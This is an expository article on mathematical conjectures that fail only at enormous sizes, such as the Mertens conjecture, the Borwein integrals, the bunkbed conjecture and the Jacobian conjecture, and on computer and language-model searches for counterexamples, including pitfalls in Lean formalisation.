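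The disproofs of the three conjectures never depended on the hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis does, however, turn several conditional results about the same quantities into theorems:

- For any ε > 0, however small, M(x) is at most a constant times x^(½ + ε). Mertens was wrong about the exact limit √x, but the true growth is barely faster, if it is faster at all.
- Skewes's bound of 1933 now holds without any assumption. The larger bound of 1955 was needed only to cover the possibility that the hypothesis was false.
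- The difference between π(x) and li(x) is smaller than √x × ln x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 on, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived from the hypothesis in 1976. At 10¹⁰ it allows a difference of about 92,000, and the actual one is about 3,100.
- In Revers's theorem on sign changes, the restrictions on the window and one of the error terms drop out. They were there to allow for zeros with real part other than ½ beyond the height that computers had checked.

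Rubinstein and Sarnak's figure is still conditional, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that the γ are linearly independent. Martin and colleagues describe Stieltjes's claim that M(x)/√x stays within fixed limits as unresolved, but incompatible with the Riemann hypothesis and linear independence together. Since the hypothesis is now a theorem, a proof of linear independence would be enough to refute the claim.

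Studies of other prime races, such as the one between primes that leave remainder 3 and those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, usually make the same two assumptions. There the relevant zeros belong to relatives of the zeta function, so the assumption about them is the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge's release proves that hypothesis too.

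The proof also changes how we should read the history of the Pólya and Mertens statements, because either one would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that some zero had a real part β greater than ½. After division by √x, its wave would not keep a fixed height but grow like x^(β − ½). Such a wave would eventually carry L(x) above zero and |M(x)| past √x. If L(x) never became positive, or |M(x)| never reached √x, there could be no such zero. There could be none with real part below ½ either, because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs around ½. (A rigorous argument for L(x) uses a theorem of Edmund Landau about quantities that never change sign, since many growing waves might in principle cancel.)

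So two false statements each imply a true one. This is logically consistent, but it limits what we can learn by testing a conjecture's consequences. By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed that more than 12 trillion zeros have real part ½. All of them agreed with a consequence of the Mertens conjecture, even though the conjecture had been known to be false since 1985. We now know that every other zero agrees too, so checking zeros could never have disproved the conjecture.

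The proof removes one obstacle to finding where the Mertens conjecture first fails. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* notes that if the conjecture held for all x up to e raised to 10¹⁹, there could be no simple zeros with real part above 0.51 up to an imaginary part of e raised to 10¹⁶. In 2025 that was far beyond anything mathematicians could prove, and the paper suggested that trying to find the first counterexample precisely was therefore futile. The Riemann hypothesis now supplies that information and more, since it puts the zeros on a single line. But the first failure depends on where along that line the zeros fall, and on when enough of their waves align.

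## Other patterns that break late, and why

The conjectures about L(x), M(x) and li(x) fail late because many small waves have to line up before the pattern breaks. Other patterns break late for different reasons. For some, a short calculation gives the exact place where the pattern ends, even though no computer could reach it by checking cases.

### A total that creeps up to a limit

The function sinc(x) is sin(x)/x, with sinc(0) = 1. Its integral from 0 to infinity is π/2. The integral stays exactly π/2 when sinc(x) is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13). Multiplying by sinc(x/15) as well lowers it by about 0.000000000023. These are called the Borwein integrals, after David Borwein and his son Jonathan, one of the two Borweins who collected the false formulas with billions of correct digits.

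The reason is easiest to see with random numbers. Suppose we pick a random number between −1/3 and 1/3, another between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, one for each factor after the first, and call their total S. The average of cos(xs) over s between −1/3 and 1/3 is sinc(x/3), so the product of the later factors is the average of cos(xS). The integral of sinc(x) × cos(xS) is π/2 if S is between −1 and 1, and 0 if S is outside that range. The whole integral is therefore π/2 times the probability that S is between −1 and 1.

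| Last factor | Largest possible S | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| sinc(x/3) | 0.3333 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/5) | 0.5333 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/7) | 0.6762 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/9) | 0.7873 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/11) | 0.8782 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/13) | 0.9551 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/15) | 1.0218 | π/2 − 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With terms up to 1/13, S cannot reach 1 or −1, so the probability that it stays between them is exactly 1. Once 1/15 is included, S can exceed 1, but only if all seven random numbers land very close to their upper limits, which happens about seven times in a trillion. S falls below −1 equally often.

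With a higher limit, the pattern breaks later and by a smaller amount. If the first function is sin(12x)/x and the others are sinc(x), sinc(x/3), sinc(x/5) and so on, S has to pass 12 before the pattern breaks. That takes about 3.7 billion factors, and *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (2015) calculates that the integral then falls short of π/2 by a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻³⁹²²⁷¹⁶⁵⁵⁶⁵.

In *Fun With Very Large Numbers*, Robert Baillie takes the same idea much further. Let F(x) be a product of factors sinc(a₀x), sinc(a₁x) and so on. By Baillie's formula, ½ + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + … equals the integral of F from 0 to infinity whenever a₀ + a₁ + … is at most 2π. The function F is a mixture of waves whose highest frequency is a₀ + a₁ + …. A wave of frequency 2π has the same height at every whole number, so it contributes to a sum over whole numbers as a constant would. Below that frequency, the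 sum and the integral agree.

With a = 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, the total first passes 2π at the term 1/80,499. The two sides then differ by about 8 × 10⁻²²⁶⁵⁷⁷, so a numerical comparison would need more than 226,000 digits to detect the difference. Baillie then takes the reciprocals of the primes that end in 9 (19, 29, 59, 79 and so on). Their total up to x is roughly (ln ln x)/4 − 0.264. At x = 10¹⁹ the total is only about 0.68, still far below 2π (about 6.28), and Baillie estimates that the formula holds for about 10¹⁰²⁸³²⁷³²¹⁶⁵ factors. The formula must eventually fail because the total grows without limit, but the exponent is approximate because Baillie dropped an error term.

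### A common factor that algebra forces

Programming Praxis' *8424432925592889329288197322308900672459420460792433* (2020) is an online programming exercise about whether n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 ever share a factor greater than 1. One reader checked every n up to 10 million and found none for which they do. The smallest such n is the 52-digit number in the exercise's title.

A smaller pair shows why a case must exist. For every n,

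(2n + 3)(n² + 1) − (2n − 1)((n + 1)² + 1) = 5.

Any number that divides both n² + 1 and (n + 1)² + 1 must divide the left-hand side, so it divides 5. Both are divisible by 5 when n = 2 (the values are 5 and 10) and at every fifth n after that. The number 5 is the *resultant* of the two polynomials, a whole number computed from their coefficients alone.

The resultant of n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 is a prime p of about 8.9 × 10⁵¹, and no other prime can divide both numbers. Because the resultant contains p only once, exactly one remainder on division by p makes both numbers multiples of p. The conjecture that the two numbers never share a factor therefore fails exactly once in every p consecutive values of n. The remainder is about 8.4 × 10⁵¹, so the first failure occurs at that value of n. If every remainder from 0 to p − 1 were equally likely, the chance of a failure below 10 million would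 be about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

Most conjectures of this type fail much sooner. An OEIS entry covers the same question with 17 added instead of 9. For cubes the resultant is 7,804, which is 4 × 1,951. The factor 2 can't divide both numbers, because one of them is always odd, but 1,951 divides both at n = 1,925. For even exponents the first failure is always n = 1. For odd exponents the first failures listed include 2, 15 and 53, but also a number with 25 digits. Someone who had tried a few exponents and seen the pattern break early each time would have had no reason to expect that the first failure for another exponent would be a 52-digit number.

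### Solutions that are few and far between

Euler knew that a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes, and he proposed an extension. A fourth power should never be the sum of three positive fourth powers, a fifth power never the sum of four fifth powers, and so on. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

In the equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, both sides are 61,917,364,224. Roughly 14 million sets of four positive whole numbers have a smaller sum of fifth powers, and none of those sums is a fifth power.

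Fourth powers held out for another twenty years. Noam Elkies used the theory of elliptic curves to find a solution whose largest number is 20,615,673. Roger Frye then searched by computer for the smallest one:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Here about 10¹⁶ smaller triples fail. A rough count shows why one should expect a few solutions, although no algebraic identity forces this one to exist in the way the resultant forced a common factor. The number of triples up to size N grows like N³, while only about one number in 4N³ near N⁴ is a fourth power. These two effects cancel, so if sums of fourth powers behaved like random numbers, the expected number of solutions would be about the same in every range that spans a factor of ten, such as 1,000 to 10,000 or 10,000 to 100,000. When that number is well below one, several ranges in a row can easily contain no solutions, and each range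 has a thousand times as many triples as the one before.

The same cancellation occurs for every exponent in Euler's conjecture. This calculation ignores divisibility, which rules out more candidates. A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, so at least two of the three numbers must be multiples of 5, as 95,800 and 414,560 are.

### A graph that has to be large

Pieter Kasteleyn's *bunkbed conjecture*, from 1985, seems almost too obvious to need a proof. Take a graph, put a copy directly above it, and join some of the vertices to their copies with vertical posts. Toss a coin for every edge on both levels and remove the edge if the coin lands tails, but keep all the posts. The conjecture says that a vertex u is at least as likely to stay connected to another vertex v on its own level as to the copy of v on the other level. After all, a route to the other level has to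 use a post as well. (The full conjecture allows any probability of removal, not only one half.)

In June 2024 Lawrence Hollom showed in *The bunkbed conjecture is not robust to generalisation* that the statement fails if edges are replaced with triples, each of which connects all three of its points or none of them. Hollom's example has ten points, six triples and three posts. In the version where a coin toss decides whether to keep each triple or its copy, the starting point reaches the far point on its own level with probability 12/64 and the far point's copy on the other level with probability 13/64.

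*The bunkbed conjecture is false* (Gladkov, Pak and Zimin, 2024) turned this into a counterexample with ordinary edges by replacing each triple with a *fan*, a path of vertices that are all joined to one hub. The hub and the two ends of the path stand in for the three points of the triple. Gladkov and Zimin had already shown that no graph can imitate a triple exactly. A fan falls short because its two ends sometimes stay connected to each other but not to the hub. The proof requires the probability of this outcome to be at most 1/400 of a margin that measures how strongly the fan behaves like a triple. The guaranteed ratio of the margin to this probability grows by only about one for every three vertices on the path, so each path has 1,204 vertices and the whole graph has 7,222 vertices and 14,442 edges.

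The violation is smaller than 10⁻⁴³³¹. For almost all outcomes of the coin tosses, the proof pairs those that connect u to v with equally likely ones that connect u to the copy of v, so they contribute nothing to the difference. The rest of the outcomes require all six fans to be in a rare state at once. Each fan is in that state with a probability of about 10⁻⁷²², and multiplying the six probabilities gives about 10⁻⁴³³⁰.

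Gladkov and colleagues also calculated that fans with 14 path vertices are enough, which cuts the graph to 82 vertices, but the violation is still only about 10⁻⁴⁷. Before finding the disproof, they had looked for a counterexample by computer. They checked a stronger version of the conjecture on every connected graph with at most eight vertices, then ran a machine-learning search on graphs with 20 and 30 vertices, estimating the two probabilities from 4,000 random trials each time. The gap shrank to less than 0.01, but it always had the sign that the conjecture predicts. The error of such an estimate falls with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting a gap of 10⁻⁴⁷ would take about 10⁹⁴ trials, and their search could not have detected the violation even if it had tested the 82-vertex graph.

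### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with carefully chosen spacing has many such pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point deep inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all of these distances into 1. With 5 in place of 65 there are 8, and with 5 × 13 × 17 there are 32. Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes get larger, and the grid has to grow to fit the longer distance.

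This gives about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs, where c can be arbitrarily close to ln 2 (about 0.693). The term c/ln ln n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ > 0, no sufficiently large set has as many as n^(1 + δ) pairs. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture.

*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog *What's new*, compares the old and new constructions. A grid point (a, b) can represent the number a + bi, and in this number system the prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from each such pair and multiplying the choices gives a number at the right distance from zero, so t such primes allow 2ᵗ choices. Larger number systems include other quantities besides i, such as √3. In a system of degree D, built from D basic quantities, a suitable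 prime can split into D factors, or D/2 pairs, so t primes allow 2^(tD/2) choices. If the primes have size about T, the construction needs n ≈ T^(tD/2) points, so each point has roughly n^(ln 2/ln T) neighbours at the chosen distance.

In Erdős's grid, D stays at 2, so larger sets need more primes, which raises T and lowers the exponent ln 2/ln T. The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and increased D instead, so the exponent stays constant.

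This sketch leaves out a serious difficulty. In most large number systems, numbers can factor into primes in more than one way, and some of the choices are lost. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened proof that limits this loss with a *Golod–Shafarevich tower*, a device from the 1960s. The tower is an endless sequence of ever larger number systems in which chosen primes split completely and the loss grows only exponentially with D. The number of choices also grows exponentially, and one can make it grow faster than the loss. The numbers form a regular lattice in a space of D dimensions. The proof projects the lattice points in a bounded region of that space onto a plane, where a great many pairs are exactly one unit apart.

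Alon and colleagues obtained an explicit δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026) raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, and the online record table *Erdős unit distance exponent* now lists 0.0358. A 1984 theorem shows that δ cannot exceed 1/3.

There seems to be no published figure for how many points the new sets need to beat the grid, but the growth rates give a rough estimate. The grid's extra exponent, 0.693/ln ln n, falls to 0.0358 when ln ln n is about 19.3, which means n has around 110 million digits. It falls to Sawin's exponent when n has about 10²¹ digits. These estimates ignore constant factors, which could move the crossover a long way. The smallest number systems in Sawin's proof have degree 16,384, and the proof bounds the corresponding sets at about 10^(2,000,000) points, well below the estimated crossover. At 10¹⁸ points the grid's formula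 gives an extra exponent of 0.19, so a computer that compared actual sets of points would have found nothing better than the grid.

Experiments with the number systems would have been just as discouraging. In his remarks in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explains that taking larger and larger sets from any single fixed system gives Erdős's growth rate again. Someone who tried degree 4, then 6, then 8 would have seen no sign that the degree matters, because the improvement appears only when the degree grows along with the set. Alon and colleagues quote the model's reasoning, which includes the idea that enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

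### Signs that a late failure is possible

Each of these patterns had a warning sign that one could have noticed without finding the counterexample. Such signs do not prove that a pattern will fail, since each case has a closely related pattern that shares much of its form and never fails.

| Sign | Conjecture that fails late | Relative that never fails |
|---|---|---|
| A growing total approaches a limit | Borwein integrals with 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … | The same with 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, which stays below 1/2 |
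| The algebra allows a common factor, but only a huge one | n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 | n + 9 and n + 10, whose resultant is 1 |
| A rough count predicts a few solutions at every scale | Four fifth powers that add up to a fifth power | Two cubes that add up to a cube |
| Only a large object has room for the structure | Bunkbed graphs with three posts | Bunkbed graphs with one or two posts |
| The evidence depends on a quantity that changes very slowly | Unit distances, with ln ln n | The fewest distinct distances among n points, whose exponent is 1 |

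Some of the signs are quick to check. Software computes the resultant of two polynomials of degree 17 almost instantly, and adding up reciprocals until they pass a limit takes a few lines of code. Either calculation finds the failure or at least proves that one exists. Checking more values of n or more digits of the integral is far slower and may find nothing.

A rough count of solutions is less informative. It can suggest how far to search but not whether the search will succeed, because it also predicts solutions for cubes, where a theorem rules them out. Slow growth is a reason not to judge the strength of the evidence by the size of the checked range. For example, going from a billion points to a billion billion lowers the grid's extra exponent only from 0.23 to 0.19.

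Room for structure is the hardest sign to recognize, because it requires some idea of what the structure would be. For the bunkbed conjecture, there was a hint when Hollom showed that its natural extensions, to triples, to directed graphs and to a model that deletes vertices instead of edges, are all false. Much of the intuition behind the original conjecture also applies to these extensions, so that intuition was weak support for the conjecture, however many small graphs satisfied it. Four months later, Gladkov and colleagues built a counterexample to the original conjecture from one of Hollom's.

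## How counterexamples are searched for

Before Gladkov and colleagues disproved the bunkbed conjecture, they looked for a counterexample by checking every small graph and running an optimizer on larger ones. Programs that generate conjectures use both methods to weed out false candidates, and they also test candidates on libraries of unusual objects. Mathematicians have recently had striking success asking language models for counterexamples. A *survivor* is a candidate for which a stated search finds no counterexample.

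### Small graphs and strange graphs

Enumeration means testing every object up to some size. If no connected graph with nine or fewer vertices breaks a bound, the bound is proved for those graphs. But the number of connected graphs grows very fast, from 261,080 with nine vertices to 11.7 million with ten and about a billion with eleven. The smaller bunkbed counterexample has 82 vertices, so enumeration could not have found it.

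Beyond that size a search has to choose which graphs to try, and typical ones are a poor choice. The *edge connectivity* of a graph is the smallest number of edges whose removal splits it into pieces. It never exceeds the smallest number of neighbours of any vertex, because removing all the edges at one vertex cuts that vertex off. In large random graphs the two numbers are nearly always equal, so a program that tested only random graphs might conjecture that they always are. A counterexample is the barbell graph formed by joining two complete graphs of five vertices each with a single edge. Every vertex has at least four neighbours, but removing the joining edge splits the graph. Online databases such as the House of Graphs collect graphs with unusual combinations of invariants like this one.

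### Climbing towards a violation

If no stored graph violates a candidate conjecture, a program can try to build one that does. For an inequality f ≤ R, it scores each graph by the *margin*, f − R. A graph is a counterexample exactly when its margin is positive, so the program tries to maximize the margin.

A program that adds or deletes one edge at a time and accepts only improvements can get stuck before it finds a counterexample. For example, a program testing the false bound α ≤ n/2 might start from the four-vertex cycle, where α = 2 and the margin α − n/2 is 0. Deleting an edge or adding a diagonal leaves α at 2, so the program accepts neither change. Deleting both edges at one vertex would raise the margin to 1, because the isolated vertex and the two ends of the remaining path form an independent set of three.

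Many search methods are designed to get past such flat stretches, and Pastorek's AutoGraphForge includes several. *Variable-neighbourhood search* changes more edges at once when single changes stop helping. *Simulated annealing* accepts changes that lower the margin, but less often as the search goes on. The *cross-entropy method* gives every possible edge a probability, samples many graphs, and shifts the probabilities towards the edges of the best ones. In 2021 Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network builds a graph edge by edge and learns from the score of the result. He refuted several conjectures this way, in one of the first uses of machine learning to find counterexamples.

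All of these methods rely on the margin to show the way, and it was no help in the bunkbed search.

### What AutoGraphForge found

AutoGraphForge proposes its bounds from a small table of graphs and tests them on 348,207 others. These include all the small connected graphs, 28,859 graphs from the House of Graphs and 46,156 from special families. The system also tests the bounds on random graphs and further families that it generates, and runs the search algorithms on the bounds that remain. Like TxGraffiti, it adds counterexamples to the small table before proposing more bounds.

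The single pass described earlier refuted 1,249 of 3,959 candidates. Families of extreme graphs refuted 865 of these, random graphs 217, graphs from the House of Graphs 161, and all the search algorithms together six. The comparison is slightly biased against the algorithms, since they ran only on candidates that the ready-made graphs had failed to refute, and Pastorek had not tuned their settings.

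For the main run, Pastorek divided the 45 target invariants into five groups of nine. The search for each group ran on its own machine, started from the same 2,860 graphs, and stopped when a round produced no new counterexamples. The table shows how many graphs each round added.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later rounds | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 793 | 164 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 1,762 |
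| B | 499 | 56 | 11 | 24 | 25 | 1,438 |
| C | 494 | 39 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1,815 |
| D | 562 | 66 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 1,345 |
| E | 580 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1,921 |

The yield fell steeply in every group, but in group B it rose again after the third round, and the group needed nine rounds to finish. Stopping there after three rounds because the yield had fallen would have missed 49 counterexamples.

All five searches ended with a round that found nothing, and together they left 8,281 conjectures without a counterexample. Pastorek then tested each group's remaining conjectures on the graphs that the other groups had found, which disproved 1,413, or 17%. Removing 346 duplicates left the 6,522 conjectures mentioned earlier.

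At least one in six of the survivors was therefore false, even though its own search had stopped finding counterexamples. A round without counterexamples means only that the search has stopped finding them with its particular starting graphs and settings. Each group had collected graphs that broke bounds on its own nine invariants, and some of those graphs also broke bounds on others. A sixth group with different targets might well have broken more of the 6,522, though nobody knows how many.

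Pastorek also audited the 100 survivors with the highest touch numbers, meaning those that were exact on the most graphs. Of these, 49 were known theorems, two followed from stronger survivors, and one had a condition that made no difference. The other 48 were neither known nor refuted. A program sorted the survivors using the system's own records and did not try to prove or refute any of them, so the audit can't be used to estimate how many are false. For this reason, Pastorek left out a "probably false" category. The count of 49 known theorems is hard to reconcile with the paper's count of 33 known results among all the survivors.

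Pastorek did prove a few by hand. Two of them compare the *edge-cover number*, the smallest number of edges that together touch every vertex, with the *annihilation number*, the largest k such that the k smallest neighbour counts add up to at most m, the number of edges. In a regular graph with n vertices, every vertex has the same number of neighbours, r ≥ 1. The k smallest counts then add up to rk, and m is rn/2, so the annihilation number is at most n/2. Each edge touches only two vertices, so a cover needs at least n/2 edges. The edge-cover number is therefore at least as large as the annihilation number.

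The inequality goes the other way in a *bipartite* graph, whose vertices can be split into two sets with edges only between the sets. Two classical theorems show that the edge-cover number equals α if every vertex has a neighbour. Each edge touches an independent set at most once, so the neighbour counts of α independent vertices add up to at most m. The annihilation number is therefore at least α. These results are not deep, as Pastorek says, but a short argument proved them for infinitely many graphs. Pastorek has built a stage that passes surviving conjectures to automated provers, but had tried it only on trivial inequalities.

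### A counterexample with sixteen terms

The best-known counterexample of 2026 is the one that Levent Alpöge found to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. It is the map that sends a point (x, y, z) to the point (f₁, f₂, f₃), where

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's *Jacobian determinant*, the factor by which it scales volume, is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But Tao (2026) records in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, for example, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

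The three polynomials have 16 terms in total when expanded, and no coefficient is larger than 12, yet this short formula went unnoticed for 87 years.

One reason is that blind search could hardly have found it. Tao points out that the determinant of a degree-seven map can have degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients must vanish to leave a constant. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, with only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total, so one would not expect a solution. Even someone who knew that 16 terms were enough would have had about 3 × 10²⁷ ways to choose them from the 360 possible terms, before trying any coefficients.

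Another reason is that the evidence for the conjecture came from other kinds of maps. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recalls that mathematicians had proved it for maps of degree two in any number of variables and for two-variable maps of degree up to 100. Neither result covers Alpöge's map, which has degree seven and three variables. The two-variable conjecture is still open.

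### How the map escapes

Gao builds on a geometric explanation by David Speyer. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. A map that takes a tangent line and a position along it, and returns the point at that position, therefore sends two inputs to each point outside the parabola, so it is not one-to-one. Alpöge's map uses a cubic curve instead, with three tangent lines through a typical point.

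A map of this kind normally violates the conjecture's condition because its determinant is zero where tangent lines merge, which happens on the curve. A third variable makes it possible to multiply and divide by suitable powers so that the factor causing the zero cancels and leaves a constant. The map then no longer has the inputs at which tangents would have merged. As a target point approaches the curve, two of its three inputs go to infinity instead of meeting. The determinant condition restricts the map's behavior near each point and doesn't rule this out.

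Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know whether one could have found the map without AI. He explains in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that a map with a polynomial inverse cannot have a component that is a product of two nonconstant polynomials. Substituting the inverse into such a component would express a single variable, such as x, as a product of two nonconstant polynomials, which is impossible. In Alpöge's map, f₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z) is such a product.

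Van den Essen therefore started by setting the third component to x + x²y + x³z, which also factors. He assumed that the other two components contain z only to the first power, and at each step he made the simplest choice that would keep the determinant constant. The last unknown, λ, had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3. The result is Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

The algebra is elementary, so a specialist could have done it decades ago. But van den Essen had already seen the answer, which makes choosing the starting point much easier. He had also considered the simpler component x + x²y and at first assumed that extending it to three variables was "too much to hope for", but this also works after a change of variables.

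Low expectations may also have held the model back. Anthropic mentions that the prompt used for the disproof included encouragement, which it had already found useful for a result on the zeta function that Claude initially doubted.

### Late and overlooked

The Jacobian conjecture and Pólya's claim both failed after decades, but their counterexamples went unfound for different reasons. Whole numbers come in order, so anyone checking Pólya's claim case by case would eventually have reached its late failure. Polynomial maps have no such natural order, and a counterexample that fits on three lines can lie in a part of the space nobody has searched. Checking a range of cases can protect against late failures up to the range's limit, but it offers little protection against counterexamples that searches have overlooked.

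Language models seem particularly good at finding overlooked counterexamples. Count Ex Machina, a collection started by Suvrit Sra of the Technical University of Munich, lists more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro in 12 months, and many are tiny. One is a 4 × 4 matrix of whole numbers, and another consists of 3 × 3 matrices. One of the refuted statements had been published as a theorem.

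A typical example comes from a 2009 problem list. A polynomial is *stable* if it is never zero when all its variables have positive imaginary part. If it also stays the same when its variables are swapped, it can be written as a combination of standard polynomials called Schur polynomials. The problem asked whether each coefficient in this combination is at most a certain multiple of one particular coefficient. In January 2026 GPT-5 Pro found a counterexample in five variables. It is the product of five factors, each of which is a different variable plus five times the sum of the others. One of its Schur coefficients is 7,125, which exceeds the proposed limit of 5 × 1,281 = 6,405.

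Sra notes that most of these problems are known mainly to specialists, so few people may have tried to refute them. The collection also lists only successes. Adamczewski complains that such reports omit the problems on which AI failed, so no one can calculate a success rate. In his own test, the best model settled 44 of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 for each.

### Training a model to disprove

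Most training for provers uses true statements. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, made false ones by removing a condition from each of about 322,000 theorems already proved in Lean. Suppose the theorem is that an even number greater than 2 is not prime. Without "greater than 2", it becomes the claim that no even number is prime, and 2 is a counterexample.

Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 practice problems by removing a condition from existing theorems. One language model proposes a counterexample to the altered statement, and another writes a Lean proof that it works. Many problems are too hard at first, so the models also get partial credit for proving that the proposed object violates the removed condition. For example, the number 2 violates the condition n > 2. Any counterexample must violate the removed condition, since otherwise the original theorem would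 apply. Proving this is easier than proving that the object is a counterexample, and it gives the models something to learn from.

The trained system solved 222 of 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best of nine other models. With nine attempts each, the figures were 302 and 224. The models are small, and the one that wrote the proofs often did not use the counterexample it was given. The training problems were imperfect because removing a condition from a theorem does not always make it false. A reader also pointed out a mistake in the paper's formal definition of what the models were supposed to prove.

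### Refuting the wrong statement

That kind of mistake is common, and it limits what one can conclude from a refutation. The simplest case is a missing hypothesis. Every connected graph on n vertices has at least n − 1 edges. Without the word "connected", a graph made of two separate edges on four vertices is a valid counterexample, since it has two edges rather than the required three, but it doesn't refute the intended claim. In AutoGraphForge's run, disconnected graphs eliminated many bounds that tacitly assumed connectedness. This did little harm, because the system could propose such a bound again with the condition added.

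Miscalculated invariants are another source of false refutations. Pastorek warns that they are the usual cause when such a system reports a counterexample to a well-established conjecture.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the core of Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. A program can therefore disprove the claim that n − 1 is always less than n, because it fails at n = 0.

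*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics. At least 83% of the errors arose in the translation into Lean. Others came from the source, which may omit a convention that its readers take for granted or may be wrong. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, trying to prove and disprove every statement. When they inspect the results, they mostly find misstatements rather than solved problems.

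Some of these discoveries improve the original question. Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that no high power of a prime divides. Attempts to write it in Lean showed that it needed several more conditions. One excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by such a power, because the answer for them is obviously no.

Erdős Problem 728 shows how an ambiguous question can affect credit for a solution. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced on January 4, 2026 that the AI system Aristotle had proved it. The wording on the Erdős problems website was vague, so it wasn't clear that Aristotle had proved what Erdős meant. Users of the site's forum worked out the intended version, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to cover it. Mathematicians now regard the problem as solved.

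Misstated conjectures also distort success rates, because they tend to be easier to settle than the real ones. Adamczewski expects his test to contain some. When he rechecked the best model's 147 solutions with a different program, it rejected five because of a defect in the Lean statements and accepted two that the original checker had run out of resources to verify, for a total of 144. He did not check whether the other statements match the conjectures they came from. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a newer benchmark, assigns two AI reviewers to each statement. One compares it with the source clause by clause, and the other looks for a loophole that would make it easy to prove or refute.

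The Jacobian counterexample is unusually safe from this problem. Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had checked the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified it independently. A formal proof also refuted the Lean version of the conjecture in *Formal Conjectures*, which was written before anyone had a counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit the answer.

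## How machine-made conjectures have fared

Nobody seems to have followed a whole list of machine-made conjectures to the end and counted how many were true. There are a few partial counts and a growing record of what happened to individual conjectures. Much of that record dates from 2026, when AI systems began settling problems that had been on these lists for decades.

### One third false, one twentieth proved

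The most informative recent count is in *Graffiti3Loop*, by Hu, Douglas, Davila and colleagues. Their system proposes graph conjectures from a table of invariants, translates each into Lean and then tries to settle it. They selected 330 of its conjectures as a test set, Graffiti3Bench-330, and worked through them with a human-guided AI agent that could run software. This produced Lean proofs of 17 conjectures and Lean disproofs of 25. Computation found counterexamples to another 85, and a limited search found none for the remaining 203.

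Of the 330 conjectures, 110 (a third) are false, 17 (about 5%) are proved, and 203 are unresolved. The share that is true could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if all the unresolved conjectures are false, to 67%, if all of them are true. Hu and colleagues call the unresolved conjectures "likely true", but whether that is justified depends on how thorough the search for counterexamples was.

The small number of proofs is only weak evidence that few of the conjectures are true. A single graph can refute a conjecture, but a proof has to cover infinitely many, so most of the conjectures settled early in such a project will be false even if most of the list is true. The number of proofs also depends on the tools used. When Hu and colleagues gave the same problems to three open-weight Lean provers without any tools, Lean accepted none of the answers. Some failed because they relied on library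 functions that had moved or no longer existed, which is unrelated to whether the conjecture is true.

### Two hundred conjectures against twelve million graphs

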